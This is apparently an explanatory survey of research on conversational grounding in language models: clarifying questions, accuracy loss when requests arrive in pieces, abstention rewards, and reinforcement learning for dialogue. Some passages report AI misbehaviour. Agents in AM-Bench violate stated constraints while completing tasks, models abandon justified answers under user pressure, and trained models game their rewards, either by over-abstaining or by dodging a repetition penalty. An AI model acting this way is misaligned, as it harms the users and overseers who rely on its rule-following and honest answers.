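| Llama, instruction tuning | 15.2 (19) | 16.7 (29) | 2.2 (14) |
| Llama, then DPO | 11.2 (12) | 16.1 (18) | 2.1 (5) |
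| Llama, then PPO | 12.1 (13) | 14.1 (20) | 2.6 (7) |

Preference tuning lowered both models' rate of follow-ups and their agreement with the human supporters on when to use each of the three grounding acts. But Mistral's acknowledgements and clarifying questions increased, so the three acts together rose from 32.6% of its messages to 36.0%.

The Mistral figures are also noisy. The 95% confidence intervals before and after preference tuning overlap for follow-ups and for agreement on all three acts. The researchers started preference tuning from the version with the highest agreement, and a version chosen for its high score often does worse when measured again. The decline over ten versions and the similar results for Llama make a real effect likely, but its size is uncertain.

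Most of Llama's shortage of follow-up questions predated tuning. The untuned model asked them in 15.6% of messages, 12 percentage points less than people did, and DPO lowered the rate by another 4 points. It asked clarifying questions about as often as people did, but seldom at the same points in the conversation. Likelihood training might produce this pattern, since a model can learn how often people ask without learning what makes them need to.

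The preference data may partly explain the effect of tuning. In UltraFeedback, the machine-generated dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, against 18.4% of the rejected ones. Someone who compares two isolated replies sees that a question has delayed the answer, but doesn't see the better answer it might have led to. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that it trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. So the effect of preference tuning on how often a model asks questions probably depends on what the preferences reward.

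Shaikh and colleagues also tried telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions and follow-ups and to acknowledge what people said, without overdoing it. Follow-ups rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, about one and a half times the human rate. The researchers treated this as a failure because the model now asked too much for only a small gain in agreement. That seems too harsh for follow-ups, where agreement with human supporters on when to ask them (κ) rose from 0.12 to 0.26, the highest of any model in the study and much closer to the 0.36 between therapists. The prompt failed more clearly on clarifying questions, which the model still asked in only 1.2% of messages, and their timing matched the human supporters' slightly less often than chance.

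### What users end up correcting

*Grounding Gaps* placed a model in conversations between two people. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied people's direct conversations with an assistant. They used 55,344 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which also ran on OpenAI's models. They compared these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, a Wizard-of-Oz collection in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages.

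The model assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, while the human assistants in MultiWOZ did so in 5%. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant responds to "Write a story" by explaining how to plan a story and then adding a sample. With a long reply like this, an assistant can cover several possible meanings of a request without asking which one the user meant, but the user then has to find the useful part. Users of the model assistants corrected or rephrased their requests in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous half hour.

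Corrections also tended to come in runs. The chance that a user's message was a correction or a rephrased request rose from 12% at the start to 30% after another such message in WildChat, and from 8% to 32% in Bing Chat. This doesn't prove that one misunderstanding causes the next, since some requests are hard to state or beyond the model's abilities and would produce repeated corrections anyway. Accuracy also falls when users reveal a task over several turns.

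In these logs, the model assistants acknowledged users too much, whereas GPT-3.5 had acknowledged them too little in *Grounding Gaps*. The two studies don't really conflict, because *Navigating Rifts* also counted as acknowledgements openings that repeat part of the request, such as "I can help you write a story", which are weak evidence that anything has become common ground. In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open models could use facts from earlier in a conversation, such as the colour of the sofa in the second house their partner had visited. Even with the whole conversation as input, none scored above 58% on any type of question. People scored 87.5% in a validation study.

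*Navigating Rifts* compares language models, which asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, with the people using them, who asked in 6%. It is often cited for the resulting finding that models are three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. But users and assistants have different roles, and a user who gets a long, confusing answer has plenty of reason to ask what it means. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so this comparison is not evidence that models clarify less than people in the same role.

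That doesn't show that 2% is enough for a general assistant, because MultiWOZ requests are narrower than many in WildChat. The evidence on follow-ups is stronger. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the model assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants in MultiWOZ. However, the researchers had trouble telling follow-ups from clarifying questions when they labelled conversations by hand.

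### Testing whether models ask when they should

To test more models, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from the WildChat logs. They first trained a forecaster, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from a user's message what that user would do next, without seeing the assistant's reply. They then picked messages in four groups, based on what the forecaster predicted the user would do: ask a follow-up, correct the assistant, ask for clarification, or none of these.

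The scoring rule assumes that a good assistant would have acted first. If the user was going to ask a follow-up, the model should ask one. If the user was going to correct the assistant or ask what it meant, the model should ask a clarifying question. In the remaining cases, the model should ask nothing.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all of which newer models have since replaced. Average accuracy was 23%, about what a program that never asked a question would have scored, since about 24% of the test messages needed no question. The models did the right thing 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was.

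The forecaster is a weak foundation for a benchmark. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.61, which means that, given a random message of each of two kinds, it would rank them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the researchers kept only messages for which its prediction was right, and then took those on which it was most confident. The labels therefore match what users did next more closely than an AUC of 0.61 suggests.

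A bigger problem is inferring what the assistant should have done from what the user did. One RIFTS message is just "I need to remove a heart", and almost any helper would ask what that means. In another, the user asks what causes tailbone pain. RIFTS marks a direct answer to that as wrong because the forecaster predicted that the user would ask for clarification afterwards. But many people would rather read a list of common causes and then ask about one of them than answer questions first. The 2% figure is good evidence that these models almost never asked for clarification, but it exaggerates how often they should have asked.

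The researchers also used a forecaster to decide, for each message, whether to tell Llama 3.1 8B to ask a follow-up or clarifying question. Llama's accuracy rose to 54%. This shows that a small model can ask questions when instructed to. It is a less convincing test of identifying when to ask, because a forecaster trained in the same way had chosen the test messages.

Earlier evidence suggests that models can recognise a good clarifying question more reliably than they produce one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Establishing Conversational Grounding* (Mohapatra, Romary and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 by giving it two possible replies at points where a conversation needed grounding. In one case, a partner suddenly writes "with silver latch to it", and the model has to choose between asking what has a silver latch and pretending to know. GPT-4 chose correctly in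 85% of the cases with an unclear reference, and in 85% to 100% of the cases of each other kind. There were only 20 cases of each kind, and choosing a question that someone else has written is easier than writing one.

### Models from late 2025 and 2026

Newer models readily ask for information when a developer tells them what to find out. In one *NC-Bench* test (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026), the model plays a used-car salesman whose instructions list the details to collect, such as car type and price range. Across several such roles, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for missing details in 91.7% of cases, and six small open models did so in 78% to 93%. This is much like filling in the slots of an old booking system. The models did worse when they had to say less. When a user asked them to repeat something, they did so only 21% of the time and usually reworded it instead.

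Without a list, models differ far more. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated office tasks with some information missing and a tool for asking the user. The tasks came from *LHAW* (2026), whose own tests tell agents to ask for missing details but leave them to decide whether anything is missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That label is debatable because every task lacked some information, even if agents could finish some tasks without it.

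When these models did ask, they often asked late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task, and Claude asked its first halfway through. In a separate experiment on shorter tasks, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points. When the goal was unclear, the agent solved 40% of the tasks at least once in three attempts if it never learned the goal, 78% if it learned the goal a tenth of the way through, and 44% if it learned the goal halfway through. By then the agent had done much of its work on the wrong assumption.

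A high rate of asking doesn't prove good judgement either. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method for training agents to ask for clarification, and its agent did so for 85.6% of vague instructions. Other methods in the comparison had similar rates but differed substantially in how well they distinguished vague instructions from complete ones.

The most extensive data from real use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, with whichever Claude models people were using. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog post from the software company Cosmic, on the most complex tasks Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

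In Anthropic's breakdown of those stops, 13% dealt with vague or incomplete requests, while 35% offered the user a choice between approaches and 12% asked for missing passwords or other access. Anthropic takes the higher rate on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so even an agent that stopped at random decisions would stop more often on them.

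Claude Code settles most details without asking, and users may well want it to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how hard a mistake would be to fix. A poorly named variable takes seconds to change, but a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

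Rules about what an agent may do are a harder case because an agent can break them and still finish its task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and the information it receives. Each of the 48 tasks came in a complete version and in versions with an unclear or missing goal, context or constraint. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57 percentage points. When a constraint was unclear or missing, that share fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73 points.

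Some of that 73-point drop was unavoidable, because half of these versions omitted the rule and the agents still had to follow it. The other half stated it ambiguously, so an agent could ask what it meant. To estimate how much the agents' questions could help, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which an agent had asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version. This recovered some of the unfinished work, but most of the rule violations remained. An agent soon has trouble continuing without a goal, but it can keep working after missing a rule.

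How often assistants asked also varied more between harnesses than between models. So the figures for Claude Code probably depend partly on how Anthropic designed the product, including its Plan Mode, and the same model might ask more or less often in another harness.

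## What goes wrong when the request arrives in pieces

An assistant that doesn't ask for missing details may get them anyway, because people often start with a rough request and add to it over the next few messages. By the last message, the assistant has the same information that a complete request would have given it at the start. In experiments it still does much worse, partly because it has usually answered before all the details arrive.

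### Cutting one task into shards

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same tasks whole and in pieces. They took instructions from existing benchmarks and cut each one into shards, short messages that each add one piece of information. In one arithmetic problem, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. The first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four mention his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting.

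In a sharded simulation, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sends the first shard, then after each reply it rewords and sends the remaining shard that fits best, never revealing more than one per turn. If the assistant asks about something a shard covers, the simulated user answers with that shard. Nobody tells the assistant that more information is coming. Whenever a reply contains a full answer, a program scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out, and the assistant gets credit for its best answer from any turn.

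The researchers compared these conversations with single messages that contained either the original instruction or a bulleted list of all the shards. They used the list to test whether cutting and rewording the instruction had lost any information. It had lost little, since models scored about 95% as well on the list as on the original.

### How far the scores fall

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks. They ran every instruction ten times in each form, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Scores were on average 39% lower in sharded conversations than with the original instruction. The table shows the average of the models' published scores, out of 100.

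| Task | Original | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Arithmetic problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Summaries with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The 39% is a relative drop, from an average of about 66 points across the six tasks to about 40. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which doesn't match the results table.

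Strong models lost about as much as weak ones, and so did o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they reply. Having several turns wasn't enough to cause the problem. When two models translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores didn't fall. A model can translate the first two sentences correctly without seeing the rest, whereas a correct database query depends on all of the conditions.

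### Aptitude and unreliability

An average score of 60 could mean that a model always solves six problems in ten, or that it solves every problem about six times in ten. To separate these cases, Laban and colleagues used the ten scores from repeated runs of the same instruction:

aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Laban and colleagues then averaged each measure over all the instructions. Aptitude was 16% lower in the sharded conversations than with the original instructions, and unreliability was 112% higher, at about 50 points. GPT-4.1's 90th percentile score fell from 82 to 71, and its 10th percentile score fell from 68 to 24. They conclude that models mainly become less reliable and lose only a little ability.

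However, the way aptitude and unreliability are measured makes that conclusion more likely. On four of the six tasks an answer is either right or wrong, so a model that solves an instruction in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 on it, the same as a model that solves it every time. A fall from ten successes to three would therefore count entirely as unreliability. Someone who has only one conversation with the assistant would be less likely to get a right answer, whether the drop was classed as lost aptitude or as unreliability.

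Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't remove the unreliability. With both the assistant and the simulated user at a temperature of 0, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 30 points in sharded conversations, compared with 3 when it received the original instruction whole. Even at that setting, tiny numerical differences in the hardware occasionally change a token, which can send the conversation in a different direction over several turns.

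### How an early answer becomes an anchor

Suppose the assistant has been told everything about Jay except that the snowballs melt. It calculates that he needs 60/20 = 3 hours. The last shard then adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour, so the correct answer is 60/(20 − 8) = 5 hours. A model that started again from the facts would find this easily. But the assistant's earlier reply is now part of the text it is continuing, and a natural continuation is to adjust the 3 hours. It might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in that time, add 1.2 hours to replace them, and answer 4.2 hours, which leaves out the snowballs that melt while Jay makes the replacements.

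That reply is invented, but Laban and colleagues print a real one with a similar error. The simulated user asked Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model made up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and estimated their calories. The user then said that Andrew had baked 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and the model added these to its list. When the user added that a mini pastry has a third of the usual calories, the model also revised its estimates for some of the invented pastries. Its final answer of 45,000 calories covered only the muffins. The correct total was 85,000.

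In the logs, Laban and colleagues found four habits that went with low scores:

- Assistants answered too early. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.
- They built new answers on top of old ones. Final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message, and even the correct programs were 27% longer.
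- They neglected the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, which adds documents at each turn, summaries from the eighth turn took 20% of their citations from the newest documents and 8% from those of the second turn.
- They wrote too much. On five of the six tasks, conversations with longer replies had lower scores, perhaps because a longer reply contains more assumptions.

These are correlations, and the one for early answers may be partly an artefact. A simulation stops at the first correct answer, so a correct first attempt is also the last turn of its conversation. If the researchers measured how late an attempt came relative to the number of turns that actually took place, every correct first attempt would count as late.

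### Asking the question last

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied when the model saw the question. They cut 1,035 medical cases into shards and gave them to 11 models in two ways. In one, the diagnostic question and the possible answers came first, and the researchers told the model to wait until it had enough information. In the other, the same shards came in the same order but the question came last, so the model couldn't answer early.

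On cases from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-5-mini's first answer was correct 76.5% of the time when the question came first and 95.0% when it came last, almost the same as when the whole case arrived in one message (95.5%). More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, despite an instruction to wait. Med42-70B, a model tuned for medicine, chose a diagnosis in 99.9% of cases before it had read anything about the patient.

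Striking evidence also seemed to prompt early answers. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately in 75% of cases when laboratory results arrived at the second of ten turns, and in 14% when they arrived at the fifth. This comparison overstates the effect of the results, because the model had often already answered by the fifth turn.

Laban and colleagues write that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". GPT-5-mini usually did recover. When the question came first, its answers after the final shard were correct 94.8% of the time. Med42-70B also improved, from 38.5% to 68.3%, but remained well below the 86.3% it achieved with the whole case in one message. GPT-5-mini is newer than the models in the original study, but recovery is also easier in this task, because replacing one multiple-choice answer with another is easier than finding every line of a program that depends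 on a wrong assumption. Even when a model recovers, the correction doesn't help a patient who has already acted on the first answer.

### Repeating what the user has said

If an assistant simply lost track of earlier messages, repeating them should fix the problem. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on four of their tasks. In one, each user message repeated all the earlier shards. In the other, the conversation ran as usual until the user sent a final message saying that the assistant's answers had been wrong and listing all the shards again.

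| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated shards | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded, with earlier shards repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Sharded, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Both kinds of repetition helped, but neither restored the original score. In the last row, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than with the concatenated list, even though the final message contained the same facts and the model had already had several chances to answer. Forgetting therefore can't be the whole explanation. The main difference is the conversation that came before, including the model's own wrong answers.

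The researchers also told GPT-4o in advance that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, but this helped even less, raising its average by one point. They advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the assistant to summarize everything they have told it, then paste the summary into a new conversation, which won't contain the old answers.

### Whether real users behave like this

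The simulated user's odd instructions describe a lazy person in a hurry who reveals at most one fact at a time and never asks a question. Real users can say more at once, and they react to what they read. Someone who sees an answer of 3 hours may object that snowballs melt, and Andrew would surely say that he hadn't baked any croissants. The simulated user occasionally corrected the assistant, but usually just sent the next shard.

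Laban and colleagues accept that their simulated conversations are unnatural and call the experiment a stress test, but they argue that it is too easy for the models. The aim is clear from the first message, all the information has arrived by the end, and the user never misunderstands a term or gives up in frustration. They also split a set of complex instructions into anywhere from two to eight shards, and two shards were enough to raise GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 points to 49. They therefore think real conversations probably go worse than simulated ones.

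That is plausible for users who change their minds or never finish explaining. The researchers cite a study in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. It is less plausible for users who spot a wrong assumption and correct it at once, and the simulations don't measure how common either kind of user is. The 39% figure is therefore good evidence of a weakness but a poor estimate of its effect on a typical conversation.

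### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 39% is relative to the original instruction, whereas The Decoder describes the 33% as relative to the concatenated list. The older models lost about 36% relative to that list.

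The original paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) mention concerns that the paper's models are dated but consider its conclusions still relevant. The rerun supports those conclusions for models up to early 2026, though developers have since released stronger ones.

### Rewarding a model for holding back

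Training a model only on whether its answers are correct gives it little reason to wait, because a wrong guess earns no less than silence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, therefore also rewarded abstaining, which means declining to answer because information is missing. Their model went through whole conversations, replying to each shard, and its last reply earned a reward r:

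- r = 1 if it had received every shard and its answer was correct
- r = 1 if the researchers had withheld some shards and it abstained
- r = 0 otherwise

Training began with whole problems, then progressed to conversations that split each problem into two shards, then three, and so on up to five. The model moved to the next stage when its average reward reached 80% of its level on whole problems. Starting with long conversations would have produced too few correct answers for the model to learn from.

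The sharded score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its concatenated score. When shards were missing, the model abstained 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. It had trained only on arithmetic and programming, but its sharded score on database queries also rose, from 46.1 to 63.2. Fine-tuning the same model on output from Gemini 2.5 Pro left the ratio of sharded to concatenated score almost unchanged at 62.7%. That is a weak test of learning from examples, because Gemini's own ratio was only 56.6%.

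The proportion of conversations with missing shards matters a great deal, as tests on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B showed.

| Training conversations with missing shards | Sharded score as % of concatenated | Abstained when shards were missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| None | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Without any reward for abstaining, the model got better at the tasks but abstained even less than before. When the reward was too high, it learned to abstain from nearly everything, which is easier than solving problems.

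Abstaining also suits some kinds of missing information better than others. The model can tell that it doesn't have enough information if Jay's target of 60 is missing. But if the melting is left out, the problem looks complete and 3 hours is a sensible answer. A model that abstained there would have to treat many ordinary questions as incomplete. Instead, it needs to be able to drop its answer when the new fact arrives. The reward also depends on a fixed word, "Abstain", so a last reply that asked how many snowballs Jay wanted would earn nothing, even though it would help the user more.

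*Found in Conversation* (2026) instead uses the model as its own teacher. It trains the model's last reply in a sharded conversation to match how the model behaves when it gets the whole request at once. For the earlier turns, the model learns to wait through ordinary likelihood training on examples. After tests on five models, the paper calls the performance loss from incomplete requests "largely closeable", though the tests used only about 100 instructions per task. If that holds up, a model can learn to wait from text alone, as long as the text contains examples of waiting.

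### Giving up a justified abstention

A model that abstains correctly may still give in when the user suggests an answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. They removed the correct answer, so that the right choice was "none of the above", and then suggested the wrong answers one at a time, asking the model to stick or switch. In a parallel test, the correct answer was available from the start, and the model had to choose and keep it.

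On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, GPT-5.2 chose the correct answer and kept it to the end in 81.5% of cases, but it chose "none of the above" and kept that in only 48.8%. On US licensing questions, the figures were 89.8% and 69.5%, and for the older GPT-4o they were 80.0% and 41.0%.

Guo and colleagues suspect that tuning on human feedback has made models too agreeable. But abstaining is also harder to defend than a correct answer, because a model that has abstained has no answer to compare suggestions with and must judge each one on its merits. To test whether models were doing this, the researchers waited until a model had abstained and then suggested either the correct answer or a wrong one. On difficult cases from medical journals, Qwen 3 32B accepted 47.2% of both the correct and the wrong suggestions, so their content seems to have made no difference. GPT-4o accepted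 94.4% of the correct suggestions and 53.0% of the wrong ones.

GPT-5.2 did much better, accepting 92.9% of the correct suggestions and 20.1% of the wrong ones. But a model with a one in five chance of accepting each wrong suggestion will still give up about half of its justified abstentions after three wrong suggestions in a conversation.

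## Training on the outcome of a conversation

Likelihood training compares each word the system predicts with the word a person wrote. Reinforcement learning instead lets the system hold a conversation, scores the result, and makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. Researchers used it for telephone systems well before large language models existed. To do so, they had to describe a conversation as a series of decisions.

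### What the system knows and what it can do

Telephone systems had to act on words they had often misheard. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put the error rate of speech recognisers at 15% to 30% of words in places such as cars. They reviewed systems that deal with this uncertainty by treating a conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its main parts are:

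- The state is the true situation, which the system can't see. It consists of the user's goal, what the user actually just said, and the relevant history of the conversation.
- The observation is what the speech recogniser reports, which may be wrong.
- The action is what the system says or does next. A policy chooses it.
- The reward is a number that the system receives after each action. The return is the total over the conversation, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and can make later rewards count for less.

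Because the state is hidden, the system keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to every possible state. After it takes action a and receives a new observation o′, it updates the belief:

b′(s′) = η · P(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts how the state may have changed. Multiplying by P(o′ | s′, a) then gives more weight to states that would make the new observation likely, and η rescales the results so they add up to 1.

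Suppose a caller wants to book a flight to either Austin or Boston and won't change their mind, so the sum returns the old belief. Based on past calls, the system starts with a probability of 0.6 for Boston and 0.4 for Austin. The recogniser outputs "Austin", which it does 70% of the time when a caller says Austin and 20% of the time when a caller says Boston. Austin gets 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and Boston gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which rescale to 0.70 and 0.30. The system then asks whether the caller said Austin, and the recogniser, which gets 90% of such answers right, outputs "yes".

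| After this event | Austin | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Call begins | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Recogniser reports "Austin" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Recogniser reports "yes" | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In one system that Young and colleagues describe, the reward was 20 for a successful dialogue minus the number of turns. If booking takes one turn, booking Austin straight after the first report has an expected return of 20 × 0.70 − 1 = 13. Asking first takes two turns but leads to the right city 90% of the time, for an expected return of 20 × 0.90 − 2 = 16. Asking again after a "yes" would waste a turn, because a "no" would only cancel out the earlier answer and the system would still book Austin. Designers don't have to write a rule about when to confirm, because the reward determines when a question is worth a turn.

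Real systems can't do this calculation exactly. Young and colleagues note that even a moderately sized system can have more than 10 billion states, so developers group similar goals and base decisions on a few features of the belief. Systems built on neural language models usually drop the explicit belief and infer what the user wants from the conversation so far.

### The policy gradient

A developer can't adjust a model's parameters θ by differentiating the return directly, because it depends on a booking database or another person's behaviour. The policy gradient avoids this problem. Let p_θ(d) be the probability of a whole conversation d, and R(d) its return. The quantity to raise is the average return:

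J(θ) = Σ_d p_θ(d) R(d).

Since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p,

∇J(θ) = Σ_d p_θ(d) R(d) ∇log p_θ(d).

The log-probability of a conversation is a sum of terms for the system's utterances and the partner's replies, and the partner's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. If π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the model gives to utterance aₜ after history hₜ, what remains is

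∇J(θ) = E[ R(d) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ].

The system holds many conversations, and training makes each utterance it chose more probable in proportion to the return of that conversation. The term ∇log π_θ also appears in likelihood training, but here the model trains on its own utterances, weighted by the return. In the help desk example, the message that fixed the printer would count for more than the one that led the customer to reinstall the wrong driver.

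If every return is positive, this procedure raises the probability of everything the model says, including its mistakes. Developers therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return so far. With an average of 5, a conversation that scores 8 has a weight of +3 and one that scores 2 has −3. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing their expected value.

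### Which utterance deserves the credit

The formula multiplies every utterance in a conversation by the same return. If a booking system asks for the date, remarks on the weather and then books the right flight, the remark gets as much credit as the question. Training on many conversations should reveal which utterance helped, because remarks about the weather also occur in failed bookings, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose asking for the date raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. The difference would reach two standard errors only after about 200 conversations with the question and 200 without it, and a policy has many such choices to learn. Young and colleagues report that one policy gradient method needed around 100,000 dialogues, far more than volunteers could supply, so developers trained against user simulators.

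Comparing several utterances at the same point in the same conversation would isolate the effect of each one. But *MICA* (2026), which trains systems for emotional support, points out that the number of conversations needed grows exponentially with the number of turns. Five alternatives at each of ten turns would require nearly 10 million conversations. *MICA* instead combines an immediate score for each turn with the rewards that follow it.

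Scoring each turn gives faster feedback, but someone has to decide what a good turn is. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) trains sales agents with a reward at the end of the session and rules that score every turn for repetition, length and tone. An agent can follow all of those rules without making a sale. Guessing which turns mattered can also make training less effective. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) studied agents that use software tools over many turns and found that spreading the final reward evenly worked better than concentrating it on turns chosen by a rule of thumb. A control experiment with shuffled credit indicated that the harm came more from concentrating the reward than from the choice of turns.

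### Rewards for good chat

Open-ended chat has no booking to check, so its developers have to invent a reward. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, combined three:

- Ease of answering, r₁, is high when an utterance is unlikely to provoke a dull reply. The researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and used the average negative log-probability per token that an ordinary likelihood model gave them.
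- Information flow, r₂, is low when two consecutive turns by the same speaker have similar meanings. It is the negative logarithm of the similarity between the network's representations of the two turns.
- Coherence, r₃, is the mutual information score that Li had already used to choose replies, with both of its parts adjusted for length.

The total reward was r = 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃. The model was trained by self-play, in which two copies received a line of film dialogue and took turns replying, for two turns at first and later for up to five. Training then weighted the gradient for every utterance by the reward of the whole conversation.

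Simulated conversations with the reward-trained model lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for the mutual information model and 2.68 for the likelihood model. The researchers counted a conversation as over when a speaker repeated itself or gave one of eight listed dull replies. The reward penalised much the same behaviour, so the longer conversations are mainly evidence that training raised the reward.

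Human judges provide more independent evidence. They preferred the new model's five-turn conversations in 72% of cases and the mutual information model's in 12%. For single replies, the split was only 40% to 36%. However, the judges read conversations between two copies of a model rather than talking to one themselves.

The model learned to reply with questions of its own. It answered "How old are you?" with "I'm 16, why are you asking?" and "What's your full name?" with "What's yours?" Both replies are easy to respond to, but the second doesn't answer the question. The model also avoided the penalty for repetition, which compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker. In one simulation, the speakers alternated between asking each other's name and age, so consecutive turns differed even though the conversation repeated itself.

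Li and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made rewards can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally the rewards would come from people. The problem is more basic for task goals, because none of the three rewards depends on what either speaker wanted. The study also treats longer conversations as better, but a customer whose printer works again has no reason to keep talking. The booking reward, by contrast, deducts a point for every turn.

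### A game with a score

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used a negotiation game with an explicit goal and a result that a program can check. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player sees only their own values for the items, which add up to 10 points. They negotiate in ordinary English, and then each enters the deal they think they made. Both get nothing if the entries conflict or if they give up, which they can do after ten turns.

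The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between paid online workers, covering 2,236 combinations of items and values. The workers reached a deal 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 on average.

The first agent learned from these transcripts by likelihood training. Its network took in the number and value of each kind of item, then predicted the words of both players and then the deal. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Accepting an offer, like saying "I don't know", is often the more probable reply because there are few ways to accept and many ways to make a counteroffer.

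Lewis and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was reinforcement learning. One copy of the model negotiated against a second, fixed copy and was trained by policy gradient on its points minus a running average. A discount of 0.95 per token gave later words more credit. In a 50-word negotiation, about the average length in the data, the first word got about 8% of the weight of the last. This weighting assumes that late words matter most, which may be wrong if the opening demand set the terms. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they made one ordinary likelihood update to limit language drift.

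The second remedy was planning, which changes how the agent chooses a message and requires no further training. At each turn, the agent:

1. samples 10 possible messages from the model
2. continues the conversation to the end five times after each message, with the model writing both sides
3. works out the deal in each continuation and multiplies the agent's points by the probability the model gives that deal, because conflicting entries earn nothing
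4. averages the five results and sends the message with the highest average.

The researchers call the continuations rollouts. Each turn requires 50, and the model can produce them because it learned to predict its partner's words as well as its own.

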